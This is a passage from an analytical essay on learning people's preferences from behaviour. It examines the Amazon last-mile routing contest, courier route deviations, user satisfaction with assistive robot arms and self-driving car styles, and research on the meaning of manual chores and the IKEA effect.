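2/(n(n − 1)) × Σ(|aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁| − 1)

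If a route has four stops and a program swaps the middle two, the list is 0, 1, 3, 2, 4 and the deviation is 2/12 × 2, or 0.33. The second quantity depends on the travel time between mismatched stops, so mixing up two houses on one street raises it far less than mixing up two neighbourhoods. A perfect copy of the driver's route scores 0, and a random order scores about 0.915.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) won the prize with *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They first computed the quickest possible tours for 1,107 routes that were graded high and had no failed deliveries. The drivers' tours took 12.9% longer, an extra 23 minutes a day, and the quickest tours scored 0.070. The bags in the van are one likely reason for the difference.

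Amazon assigns every stop to a small zone with a code such as A-2.1E. *JPT Optimization*, a web page by the winning team, Just Passing Through, explains that each bag in the van probably holds the parcels for one zone. A driver who finishes one zone before starting the next can find each parcel easily, then fold up the empty bag and move it out of the way. The quickest route may switch back and forth between zones to save a few seconds of driving, but the travel times don't include the time the driver spends searching through several bags.

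The winners then measured how close a program could get by respecting zones:

| Tour | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest possible | 10,853 s | 0.0703 |
| Quickest that finishes each zone before the next | 11,235 s | 0.0487 |
| Same, with zones in the driver's own order | 11,725 s | 0.0051 |
| The driver's | 12,250 s | 0 |

Following the driver's order of zones improved the score about twice as much as finishing each zone did. But that order isn't available in advance, so a program has to predict it from past routes. Cook and colleagues' program looked for an earlier route from the same depot that covered many of the same zones, giving extra weight to high-graded routes, and used its order. The team also noticed a pattern in the zone codes. One driver went through A-2.1D, A-2.2D and A-2.3D, then came back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C.

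They turned these habits into rules and gave them to a route solver. The solver starts with a rough tour, cuts three or four of its links and reconnects the pieces differently. It keeps the change if the new tour is shorter and breaks the rules no more than the old one did. The entry scored 0.0248 in the contest.

The next two teams also relied on zones. Guo, Mo and Wang (2023), in *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix*, ordered the zones first, then the stops within each zone. They also accounted for a smaller habit, that drivers usually start with the stops that have more packages when travel times are similar. Arslan and Abay (2021), in *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery*, found that 85.2% of consecutive stops shared a zone. They multiplied the travel time between stops by 10 for a small change of zone and by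 100 for a larger one, then ran an ordinary solver. Their method took third place without learning from past routes.

*An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) shows how much the results depend on knowing what kind of habit to look for. It applies *inverse optimization*, a close relative of reward inference, to the Amazon data, searching for costs that would make the drivers' routes nearly the best available. When the program could adjust only the cost of travel between pairs of zones, its routes crossed between large groups of zones 24 to 32% more often than the drivers' did. Adding a reward for staying inside a group brought the number of crossings within 4% of the drivers'.

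But drivers presumably don't care about zones themselves. If they finish one zone before starting the next because of how the bags are packed, a program that has learned to reward finishing a zone will keep doing so after Amazon changes how it packs the vans, and drivers will make detours that have no benefit.

### What a program inherits from the drivers it copies

The contest assumed that a good route is one that a highly graded driver drove. If a program had found a route that the company, the customers and the driver would all have preferred, it would have scored worse than a program that copied the driver's route. The grade also applies to the route as a whole, so it can't be used to separate the choices that made the day go well from poor choices that happened to do no harm.

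By the estimates in the data, the drivers on those 1,107 routes arrived after the promised delivery window at 647 of about 163,000 stops. A solver that ignored the windows was late at no more than 695. When Cook and colleagues added punctuality to their best set of rules, the score got worse, from 0.0199 to 0.0215, because the drivers had not been that punctual, so the team left the windows out. This was the right decision for the contest, but it might not be right for a customer who stayed at home to wait for a parcel.

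The score can also hide lost time. A program that knows the driver's zone order scores 0.0051, which is almost perfect, yet its tours are still nearly nine minutes quicker than the drivers'. The difference arises within the zones. Drivers may be using the extra time to reach safer parking places, or they may just be inefficient, but anyone relying on the score would see no reason to find out which.

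The habits, including the orderly sweep through the zones, may not even be the drivers' own. Amazon gave the drivers computed routes, which they adjusted as they went, but did not release those routes. Cook and colleagues therefore could not say how much of what their program recovered was the drivers' behaviour and how much was Amazon's planning.

Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, give the best defence of copying drivers. They accept that drivers deviate because of both knowledge and personal preference, and that route records alone are not enough to separate the two. They therefore assume that many drivers share knowledge of traffic and parking while preferences vary between drivers, so a pattern that appears across many drivers is more likely to reflect knowledge. Their system predicts the route a driver would take, then finds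 the cheapest route within a chosen distance of that prediction.

This is a reasonable way to filter out one driver's fondness for a particular café. But preferences that nearly everyone has, such as not wanting to carry heavy boxes further than necessary, will still look like knowledge, and so will errors that nearly everyone makes.

### Couriers who take the nearest stop

*Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) offers a possible example of a shared error. It studied 1.4 million deliveries by 1,733 couriers in Shanghai over six months. The researchers did not know what navigation tools the couriers had, so they computed the best routes themselves. A courier who "deviates" in this study made a different choice from the one the researchers calculated, but did not necessarily refuse an instruction.

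The researchers took road distances from a public map and trained a model to predict a courier's speed between two places at a given hour and day of the week. Dividing distance by speed gave a predicted time for every possible leg, and a solver found the quickest order of stops. They repeated this after every delivery and compared the solver's next stop with the one the courier chose. They left out routes of 20 or more stops because the exact solution took too long to compute.

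The couriers' choice matched the solver's 47% of the time. With two parcels left the figure was 65%, and with 14 or more it fell below 30%. The couriers strongly favoured nearby stops. In the researchers' statistical model of these choices, a stop was 1.65 times as likely to be chosen if it was the solver's pick, other things equal. But another stop became the more likely choice if the solver's pick was more than 37% further away in both distance and time. Distance mattered more than time, and it mattered even more in the evening rush hour.

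American drivers do not seem to share the habit of going to the nearest remaining stop. Ghosh and colleagues simulated drivers who always did this, and the simulated routes matched the Amazon routes less closely than the quickest tour did (0.112 against 0.083, where lower is closer).

To measure what the habit cost, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul used two ratios:

- ΔR is the predicted time of the order the courier chose, divided by the predicted time of the best order.
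- ΔT is the time the courier actually took, divided by the predicted time of the order the courier chose.

The median ΔR was 1.54, so the typical route was predicted to take 54% longer than the best one. The median ΔT was 1.51, so the typical route then took another 51% longer than predicted. The researchers considered whether couriers were deviating for a good reason, to avoid traffic the model didn't account for. If so, routes that were predicted to be slower should have taken less time than predicted. The researchers found no such relationship, and concluded that couriers had no better information about traffic than the model used.

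This is good evidence against one excuse, but the size of the loss is much less certain. Nobody drove the computed routes, so their real travel times are unknown. A solver that minimizes predicted time will also tend to pick legs whose times the model has underestimated, which makes the best route look better than it is. It is odd to blame the couriers for ΔT, since ΔT would exceed 1 whenever the model underestimated travel times, whatever order they chose.

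The model's speeds also include the time spent at each address. The median was 2.85 km/h, slower than walking pace, so couriers probably spent much of the "travel" time parking, climbing stairs and waiting for someone to answer the door. The researchers treated any gap of two hours or more as a break between routes, but a 40-minute lunch counted as delay. Neither ratio measures how tiring or safe a route was, or whether the courier had somewhere legal to stop.

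### Comparing beginners with experienced drivers

Drivers' experience can help show whether a deviation that adds time reflects knowledge or a mistake. Drivers have a chance to correct their mistakes as they notice them, and they should know more about an area after a year than after a week. If experienced drivers change the plan and get better results than it would have given, their changes probably reflect knowledge, and an agent should keep them. If the changes lead to worse results, and drivers make fewer of them or lose less time on them as they gain experience, they are probably mistakes.

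Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul split the routes by courier experience at the median, 11 days of previous work. The table shows ΔR, the predicted cost of the order a courier chose.

| | 11 days or fewer | More than 11 days |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.55 | 1.54 |
| Mean | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| 90th percentile | 2.76 | 2.46 |
| 99th percentile | 8.59 | 4.36 |

Beginners' worst routes were far worse than those of experienced couriers. An order that takes more than eight times as long as necessary is hard to explain as a preference, and experienced couriers largely avoided such routes, so the test clearly suggests that these routes were mistakes. But the typical route did not improve with experience. Couriers with more than 11 days of experience gave up the same 54%, and the test cannot show why. They may like working this way, or they may have had no chance to learn, because a courier never finds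 out how long the other route would have taken.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The longest experience in the data is about 183 days, the same as the length of the records, so experience is apparently counted from the start of the records. A courier with ten years in the job could therefore appear as a beginner in the first two weeks of the data. Couriers who are bad at the work may also leave early, which would make the experienced group look better even if nobody had learned anything.

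The outcome measure should also be independent of the plan. ΔR is not, because the same model computed the best route and scored the courier's. Hours worked or the number of parcels returned to the depot would be better evidence. Amazon's grades come closer because they draw on delivery defects, but Amazon decides what goes into them.

Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul review a study in which taking cases out of the assigned order, often to do quick ones first, made radiologists less productive. But the more experienced radiologists deviated more and were also more productive, so comparing them with beginners would make deviation look useful. A fair test has to compare the same person's results with and without deviation.

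### The company, the customer and the driver

Even a perfect version of the test fails when a driver deviates for comfort and the outcome measure omits it. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a study of warehouse workers who rejected a computer's choice of box. Sometimes the workers knew the goods would not fit, and sometimes the box would have worked but taken more effort to pack. Only the first kind of refusal improves the packing, and a manager who looked only at results would class the second as an error.

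The same may be true of couriers who go to the nearest stop. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also cite evidence that people value finishing a task for its own sake. A courier who likes to see the pile of parcels shrink quickly has an experiential preference and may think it worth some extra time on the road, but timing the route measures only the extra time.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on whom the agent serves. Dieter and colleagues write that companies should "undisputably" avoid inferior routes that result from drivers' personal preferences, but a driver could disagree. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul suggest, but have not tested, showing couriers only two or three possible next stops, so that they still feel in control but cannot choose very badly. This would probably prevent beginners' worst routes, but it would also override whatever experienced couriers were gaining from their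 own choices.

Drivers' knowledge can work against customers' preferences. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) is about drivers who report a failed delivery without having attempted it. As Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul summarize the findings, drivers do this more at addresses where earlier attempts failed, where the customer is unlikely to complain and where a delivery the next day is likely to succeed. Choosing these addresses takes skill and local knowledge. A test that measured only complaints would miss the problem, because the drivers choose customers who are unlikely to complain.

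Some recent systems ask people directly. *Handling Customer Preferences in Last-Mile Location-Routing* (2026) has customers rank delivery times and collection points, and plans routes around their answers. One customer in its worked example would rather collect a parcel from point A than receive it at home at ten o'clock, but accepts the home delivery because point A is closed. *Optimizing delivery for quick commerce factoring qualitative assessment of generated routes* (2025) surveyed 20 riders in and around Bengaluru, then used a language model to check each leg of a computed route for water, railway lines, pedestrian areas, and parks or forest. Asking works for problems that riders can name, but it would not have revealed the pleasure of a shrinking pile unless someone had thought to mention it.

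Routing software is also getting more of the road information that drivers have. Amazon says a system of cameras and satellite positioning in its vans can record a road closure the same day, whereas the routing software might once have taken weeks to include it. As these delays shrink, drivers who still leave the route are less likely to be acting on better information about the road and more likely to be acting on habit or preference.

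Amazon Flex drivers, who deliver parcels for Amazon, can change how the app groups stops within a suggested route, according to the company's page *Optimizing your delivery route*. Those changes could show what drivers prefer. But turning down a route at the station may affect a driver's eligibility for the programme, according to the same page, so a driver who accepts one may be doing so only to keep the work.

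## Robot arms and self-driving cars: good performance that users dislike

The timings of a delivery route don't show what the work was like for the driver. Researchers who test robots for disabled people usually time the task and also ask users what it was like, and the users' answers often differ from what the timings would suggest. A robot may save its user effort without the user liking it any more than a clumsier one. The user may miss something they value, such as control, or may be misjudging a machine they would come to like. An agent should respect the user's reaction in the first case, but could reasonably try to change it in the second.

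### A robot arm that reaches for things by itself

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010), in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, tested a robot arm with ten people who had spinal cord injuries. The arm can be mounted on a wheelchair, but in this study it stood beside the user. Most participants could not pick up any of the six test objects without help.

The researchers randomly split them into two groups, each of which used one mode for three weeks, in weekly sessions of one to two hours. Manual users moved and turned the gripper with 18 buttons, according to Kim's slides, *Lessons Learned from A Three-Week Long User Study with post-SCI Patients*. Autonomous users clicked on an object in a camera image, and the arm moved to the object and grasped it.

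The autonomous mode took far less effort, measured in clicks. The 2010 paper also describes it as faster, but *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that times were comparable by the end, after the manual users had improved a lot with practice. The researchers measured satisfaction with a questionnaire about the arm's effect on the user's life, scored from −3 to 3.

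| | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.19 |

In interviews afterwards, users said they could benefit from the arm's autonomy but liked being in charge in manual mode. Users in autonomous mode were much less satisfied if they needed many clicks (a correlation of −0.90), while those in manual mode were nearly as satisfied however many they needed (−0.30). The researchers concluded that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's.

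When the autonomous mode worked at its best, its users were about as satisfied as the manual users, so the dissatisfaction may have come from its lapses and not from a wish to be in charge. Kim's slides similarly suggest that the autonomous mode was slower and less convenient than its users had expected.

The study is too small to distinguish between these explanations, or even to show that users preferred manual control. Both groups liked the arm. The gap of 0.19 between them is small compared with the autonomous group's standard deviation of 0.67, and the difference in self-esteem is in the opposite direction. No participant tried both modes, so none could say which they preferred.

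In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), each of 12 participants used a robotic arm to fetch a drink and make popcorn, first with shared control and then manually. Under shared control, the user moved the arm roughly into place and tapped a circle on a screen, and the arm did the fine work. Shared control cut the median workload rating from 40.4 to 22.5 out of 100 for the drink and from 50.4 to 24.6 for the popcorn. Participants succeeded in opening a cabinet in 39% of manual attempts and more than 90% of attempts with shared control.

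Even so, only six of the 12 preferred shared control. Five preferred manual control and one had no preference. Those who preferred manual control mentioned flexibility, reliability and the chance to improve their skill, and several wanted to "beat" the system's time. This study gives better evidence than the earlier one of a real difference between performance and preference. But people's preferences also differed, so an agent that gave everyone the same mode would have been wrong for about half of them.

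### Who wants more help

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues studied a robot that feeds people pieces of fruit. Each bite required decisions about how to spear the fruit, at what angle to offer it and when to offer it. In one mode the user made all three decisions, and in each of three others the robot made one of them. Ten people with limited mobility tried the robot in person, and eight more watched videos of it.

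The participants had no statistically significant preference among the modes. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, cite this study as showing that people tended to prefer more effort and more control, but the study's data are too weak to support that. The comparison also favoured the user's own decisions, because the researchers planned errors only for trials in which the robot made a decision.

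The clearest difference was that the six in-person participants with the most limited movement rated autonomy significantly higher than the other four did. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed, but also said that being able to eat on their own was very important. To this person, independence meant not needing a carer, and letting a robot make the decisions did not reduce it.

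Another participant, who already owned a robot arm without autonomous features, said that bringing one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study averaged a minute and a half. Someone who has to work that hard for control values control less. This fits evidence reviewed in *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* (2025) that help can strengthen people's feeling of control when a system is hard to operate, though perhaps not when they already feel in control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) also cites earlier findings that users want more help with difficult tasks.

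### Letting users set the level of help

If preferences vary this much, a designer could let each user adjust the robot until it feels right. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, did this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Their robot arm blended two commands:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

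When α is 0 the user has full control, and when it is 1 the robot does. The robot raised α as it grew more confident about which object the user was reaching for. Three parameters set the confidence at which help began, the confidence at which it stopped increasing, and the most help the robot could give.

Engineers would normally choose those numbers to minimize a defined measure, such as time plus effort. Gopinath and colleagues deliberately left the measure undefined. Each user first tried the arm with no help and with three preset levels of help, then asked for "more", "less", "a little more" and so on, while an operator adjusted the numbers. If a user asked for more and then for less, the next change was half as large. Within 15 minutes, every user had found a setting they were content with.

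The 17 users tuned the arm once for each of two tasks, for a total of 34 rounds. In seven rounds, they settled on a setting that was clearly slower than maximum help. In 14, they chose one that made them switch the joystick between functions more often than maximum help did. They had already tried maximum help, so ignorance of it does not explain these choices. The users with injuries asked for more help in their second round, and the others asked for less even though it made them slower.

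This method avoids the problem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an agent sacrifices whatever its proxy omits. A user who says "less" may be motivated by comfort, pride or a dislike of sudden movements, and doesn't need to know which. But tuning can satisfy a preference only if the available settings affect what the user cares about. A dial that changed only α would not have helped the participant who wanted to control the feeding robot's speed.

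Users may also stop tuning before they reach what they want. Collier and colleagues gave 24 people from the general public a dial for α, which started at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in 53.6% of the 192 trials, and in two-thirds of the trials the participant didn't move the dial during the trial. Perhaps many people like an even split, or adjusting a dial while steering an arm is too much trouble. The researchers acknowledge that the starting point may have influenced the result. Starting the dial at a random level for each person would distinguish the two explanations, because people who prefer an even split would move it toward 0.5 wherever it started.

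People may turn help down to protect their *sense of agency*, the feeling of causing what happens. In another part of the same study, participants picked up objects at fixed levels of help that they did not know, then rated statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." With more help, movements were shorter and more direct, but the sense of agency was weaker. Across trials, path length and sense of agency had a correlation of 0.52. Some trials with a lot of help still scored above neutral for agency, so direct movement and a sense of agency don't always conflict.

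### A car that drives the way its owner does

Passengers in a self-driving car still care how it drives. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested whether people prefer a car that copies their own driving style. They studied 15 students in a simulator made of a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals.

On their first visit, the students drove a 9.6-mile course with 14 tasks, such as changing lanes behind a slow car. On a later visit, they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks in four driving styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the tasks and smoothed out jerky steering that students might have recognized. They scored each style for defensiveness using measures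 such as distance to the car ahead, braking distance and speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were significantly more defensive than the students' own driving. But the difference was significant in only two of the four test tasks, and in another the average choice was slightly more aggressive.

On each task, 80 to 93% of the students preferred the driving style they believed was closest to their own, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one was. In defensiveness, the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they thought was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. One student, riding along with a recording of their own driving, said the car was leaving more room than they would have.

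The students may have wanted their own style but been wrong about what it was. Or they may have liked a ride first and then assumed that it resembled their driving, since the same interview asked about both. Telling a randomly chosen half of the riders that a certain style was theirs would help distinguish these explanations. If the label alone raised their ratings, they would be choosing the car partly because it matched how they saw themselves.

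Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) reports a larger study, in which 352 people answered 46 questions about how they drove and how they expected a self-driving car to drive. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving. This agrees with the simulator study about the direction of the preference but not about self-knowledge. If people simply wanted a car that drove as they believed they did, their answers about themselves and the car should have matched, but they matched only among people who said they trusted, or somewhat trusted, the technology. The respondents were predicting their preferences, since the survey did not include a ride.

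*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence that people prefer calmer driving. Participants in a moving simulator rode along rural roads in four driving styles, one of which mimicked their own. They preferred a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that people want their own. Ten of the 42 participants left early with motion sickness, so the results come from those who tolerated the movement best. However, a companion study, *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024), still describes the prevailing evidence as favouring people's own style.

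### Why copying the driver fails

Reward inference could fail here even if the driver made no errors. A driver knows a moment in advance that the car is about to brake and can change their mind, while a passenger feels the same braking without warning. The same person may therefore want a longer following distance as a passenger than as a driver, and records of their driving would not show that preference. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who were not in control preferred lower speeds.

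Asking the owner doesn't fix this if they have a poor idea of how they drive. A student who asked for a car that "drives like me" could get an exact copy of their own driving and complain that it drove like somebody else. But after riding in four styles, the same student could tell which one they preferred.

A simple rule such as "drive more cautiously than the owner" would also fail, as today's robotaxis show. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used driverless taxis in China, and took 22 rides themselves. Passengers complained that the cars gave way to everyone, and one reported a stop of more than 30 minutes. Other drivers also cut in front of the cautious cars, which made them brake hard repeatedly and made the ride less comfortable. A single scale from aggressive to defensive cannot represent a car that gives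 way too often and also brakes hard.

One passenger wanted to choose a faster ride when in a hurry and a smoother one when travelling with an elderly or pregnant person. A car that always drove in one style, even one copied from the passenger, could not offer that choice.

### Control, distrust, novelty or lack of practice

People might turn down an efficient arm or an assertive car for several reasons, and an agent should respond differently to each. The existing studies weren't designed to separate these reasons, but further experiments could.

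| Possible reason | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for control | Keep the motion the same, but let the user start, stop or slow it | Satisfaction rises although performance does not |
| Distrust | Show the user a long record of successful runs | The wish for manual control or extra caution weakens |
| Novelty | Offer the same choice again after months of ordinary use | The original preference fades, whichever way it went |
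| Lack of practice | Train people until they are equally skilled in both modes | More people choose the mode they had practised less |

The arm studies give the best evidence that users want control, because Gopinath's users gave up speed they knew they could have. A wish for control explains less about the cars, since none of the driving styles in Basu's simulator gave the passenger any control. The wish can also be more about not having to ask other people than about controlling the machine. Many of Deng and He's passengers felt freer in a robotaxi than with a human driver, because they could open a window or turn down the music without asking anyone. Nine of Styler's 12 participants said they would try a task with the robot arm before asking a carer.

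*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes robots that act on their own but respond to a user's natural signals, so that the user may feel in control without having any explicit control. That might be enough for someone who only wants to feel in control, but someone else might feel cheated on learning how the robot worked. Both would give the same satisfaction score at first, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to explain how the robot works and ask again.

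Distrust seems to matter more with cars. Besides the Florida survey, *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajednia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) found that trust was important in which driving style people preferred and when they took over from the car. If the car is safer than a passenger thinks, their wish for extra distance rests partly on a false belief, and they might drop it after seeing evidence of the car's safety. But fear makes the ride unpleasant whether or not it is justified, so the car should drive gently while showing the passenger that evidence.

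Distrust can't be the whole explanation, though. The four robotaxi passengers Deng and He quote complaining about excessive caution had each taken no more than five rides. If unfamiliarity always made people want a more careful car, these passengers should have been among the least likely to complain.

Novelty can make either autonomous or manual control more appealing. In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), a study of a prosthetic hand, users gave the autonomous mode relatively high ratings although it was less accurate. The researchers suspect that fascination with its human-like behaviour raised the scores. One of Styler's participants expected that once steering the arm by hand stopped being new, they would want the efficient mode for jobs such as getting a friend a drink.

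Longer studies would help, but they are rare. Kim and colleagues ran a three-week study but gave the satisfaction questionnaire only at the end, so the results cannot show whether opinions changed. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), one man used a feeding robot at home for five days and ten meals. That was long enough to show that the benefits depended on the setting, but a novelty effect could easily last five days.

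Practice is harder to isolate because it changes both how well people do and what they enjoy. Styler's participants always used manual control second, when they already knew the task, and some said it became more comfortable with practice. Training everyone to the same level would make the comparison fairer, but it would also remove the chance to improve, one of the things people liked about manual control.

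Drivers' lack of practice in the simulator raises a doubt about the main finding on cars. Haselberger and colleagues note that people in simulators without motion tend to drive too fast and have trouble with turns. Basu's students may therefore have driven more aggressively on the first visit than they do on real roads. If so, some who failed to recognize their "own" style may still have known how they normally drive. Recording people in their own cars would test this.

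### Trying the experience before choosing

In both cases, the most useful evidence came from *direct trial*, in which people try the alternatives and then say which they would keep. This suits preferences that depend on experience, because users don't need to describe or predict what they will like. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a survey about household robots, acknowledges that its respondents judged written descriptions without having experienced a robot. Trials of a single option are little better, and *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026) notes that most studies of physically assistive robots test only one level of autonomy.

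A direct trial also rules out some kinds of mistake. The commuter who walks through the park might take the road for a week instead. If he then went back to the park, a false belief about how long each route takes would no longer be a good explanation, but habit still could be. To rule out habit as well, an agent could make the road his normal route for a month and see whether he asked for the park.

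The trial has to cover the situations that matter to the user. Bhattacharjee's participants preferred to command the feeding robot by voice when they ate alone and through a screen when they ate with someone else, so testing only one kind of meal would have given the wrong answer for the other. The result also depends on which options the trial includes. Basu and colleagues admit that they learned only which of their few driving styles each student liked best, which might not be the style the student wanted.

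A user can't try out a decision that happens only once or can't be undone. Some decisions are also too small to be worth a trial, since a user who has to test every setting may as well do the task themselves. An agent could save trials for activities the user repeats often, starting with the ones where people are known to disagree.

Hiding which option is which, as Basu did, stops people from choosing a car because they think it drives like them. But when someone wants to do a task themselves because it is meaningful to them, hiding who did it would spoil the test by removing information they care about.

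## Household machines and the value of doing a chore yourself

A robot vacuum can clean a floor as well as its owner would, and few people say they enjoy vacuuming. Someone who turns down the robot may care about doing the work themselves, or may just be used to doing it. In *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, De Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023) tried to identify people who care about doing the work.

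The researchers began with 30 two-hour interviews in Asia, Europe and North America. One person in China thought that if machines did all the simple household tasks, people would stop appreciating what they had. The interviews also suggested that manual work gives people a way to escape heavy thoughts. The researchers then defined the *meaning of manual labor* as how much meaning people get from doing tasks with their hands. Wanting that meaning is an experiential preference, since a clean floor alone would not satisfy it.

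### Who resists a robot vacuum

The first of their four main studies surveyed 1,004 Swiss consumers, who rated from 1 to 7 how meaningful they found manual tasks such as cooking and cleaning. They also rated one autonomous and one conventional version of each of four household devices. Three participants would win a product they had rated highly, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Each extra point on the meaning scale was associated with a preference 0.09 points further towards the conventional products, on a scale from −6 to 6.

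The link is weak, explaining about 1% of the differences between people. It remained after the researchers controlled for age, income and enthusiasm for technology. But two of the four devices were lights and speakers, which replace very little manual work, so the link may partly reflect a general lack of interest in such products.

To test whether meaning causes the resistance, the researchers asked half of 728 North Americans to recall a manual task that had been meaningful to them, and the other half to recall one that had not. Everyone then saw a picture of a vacuum cleaner or a lawn mower with one of four descriptions, and rated the machine's value from 1 to 7.

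| Description of the machine | After recalling a meaningful task | After recalling a meaningless task |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 5.01 | 5.56 |
| Partly autonomous | 4.82 | 5.22 |
| Manual | 3.84 | 3.87 |
| Manual but "highly innovative" | 4.26 | 3.55 |

The gap was 0.55 for the fully autonomous machine (p = 0.041) and 0.40 for the partly autonomous one (p = 0.177), so only the first was statistically significant. De Bellis and colleagues conclude that people who find meaning in manual work resist machines that replace the work but not machines that ease it. These figures alone only weakly support that conclusion, because chance could easily produce such a small difference between the two gaps.

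People who had recalled a meaningful task liked the fully autonomous machine less than the other group did, but they still rated it above the other three machines, including one they would have to push. So an agent that learns someone finds housework meaningful shouldn't conclude that they want no help with it.

The recall exercise also makes the result harder to interpret. In a pretest, people rated the meaning of manual work at an average of 5.84 out of 7 after recalling a meaningful task, 4.42 after recalling a meaningless one, and 5.47 after recalling any manual task they liked. The exercise therefore worked mostly by lowering ratings among people who recalled a meaningless task. The main study left out the third group, so its result may show that remembering a pointless chore makes a robot more attractive. That would be less interesting than finding that a meaningful chore makes a robot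 less attractive.

The third study, with 405 people, gives better evidence for the distinction between replacing and easing. It compared machines that took over cooking or the dishes with machines that left part of the job to the user. For example, one cooking machine chose the ingredients and prepared the whole dish, while the other only blended and mixed. People who had recalled a meaningful task valued the fully autonomous machines less than the others did (4.49 against 4.99), but they did not value the machines that only helped any less (4.16 against 3.98). This time the difference between the gaps for the two kinds of machine was significant (p = 0.042), though it accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

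The same study tested whether identity could explain the resistance. Earlier research had found that people dislike automating activities that define who they are, as baking might for a keen baker. If identity were behind the effect, the effect should have been larger for cooking than for washing dishes, because participants considered cooking more a part of who they were. But it was about the same for both, and it remained when the researchers controlled for how strongly people identified with manual tasks.

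That shows meaning can matter without identity. But even cooking averaged only 3.95 out of 7 for identity, so the typical participant did not identify strongly with it. A devoted cook may refuse the machine for reasons of both meaning and identity.

### One sentence about spare time

In the last study, 698 people divided 100 points between manual and cognitive tasks according to how much meaning each gave them. About two weeks later, they chose between a robot vacuum and an ordinary one. For every extra 10 points someone had given to manual tasks, they were about 5 percentage points less likely to choose the robot. This link disappeared among the half of participants who saw one extra line in the robot's description, which promised time for more meaningful things than cleaning.

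De Bellis and colleagues explain this by arguing that people need meaning in general, and that family or a hobby can supply it as well as housework can. If so, the preference for vacuuming is real, but a robot does no harm as long as people fill the time with something else meaningful.

Columbia Business School's *Meaning in the Age of Autonomy*, a summary for managers, instead describes these consumers as thinking about what they would lose and ignoring what else they could do with their time. On that view, refusing the robot was a mistake, and the extra line corrected it.

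The line may also simply have persuaded people. In the Swiss survey, 68% already expected autonomous products to save them time, so the promise of free time can't have been new to many. The line also went beyond the facts by calling other activities "more meaningful" than cleaning, which a person who finds cleaning meaningful might dispute.

The study cannot separate these explanations because people made a single, hypothetical choice, but a longer study could. If another source of meaning replaces the chore, people who spend the free hour with their family should be as content six months later as before, while those who spend it working or watching television should miss the chore. In the Swiss survey, 17% of the people who expected to save time thought they would spend some of it working, and 21% mentioned television.

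If framing explains the result, telling people that some owners miss the quiet hour of cleaning should turn them back against the robot just as effectively. An agent has little reason to respect a preference that changes with the last sentence a person read, but that doesn't entitle the agent to choose the sentence.

In an article for the American Marketing Association, the study's researchers suggest that companies look for signs that people value manual work, such as washing dishes by hand or "likes" for woodworking, and then advertise the time these people would save. An agent could use the same signs to work out which chores to leave to the user.

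### Paying more for a box you built

Psychologists have also studied attachment to effort. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found in *The IKEA Effect* that people put a higher value on things they have assembled themselves, and the paper describes this as overvaluing.

In their first experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain black IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Each then bid the most they would pay for it. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at the drawn price, so a person did best by bidding what the box was worth to them. Builders bid an average of $0.78 and the others $0.48, a premium of 63%. Since the boxes were all the same, builders weren't paying more for a design that suited them better.

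In the next experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid 23 cents on average to keep it. Other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces by skilled folders. The researchers also asked 14 more students to fold a crane, bid for it and guess what the average student would bid. Their own bids averaged 19 cents and their guesses averaged 21 cents, so they seem to have believed that others would value their cranes about as much as they did.

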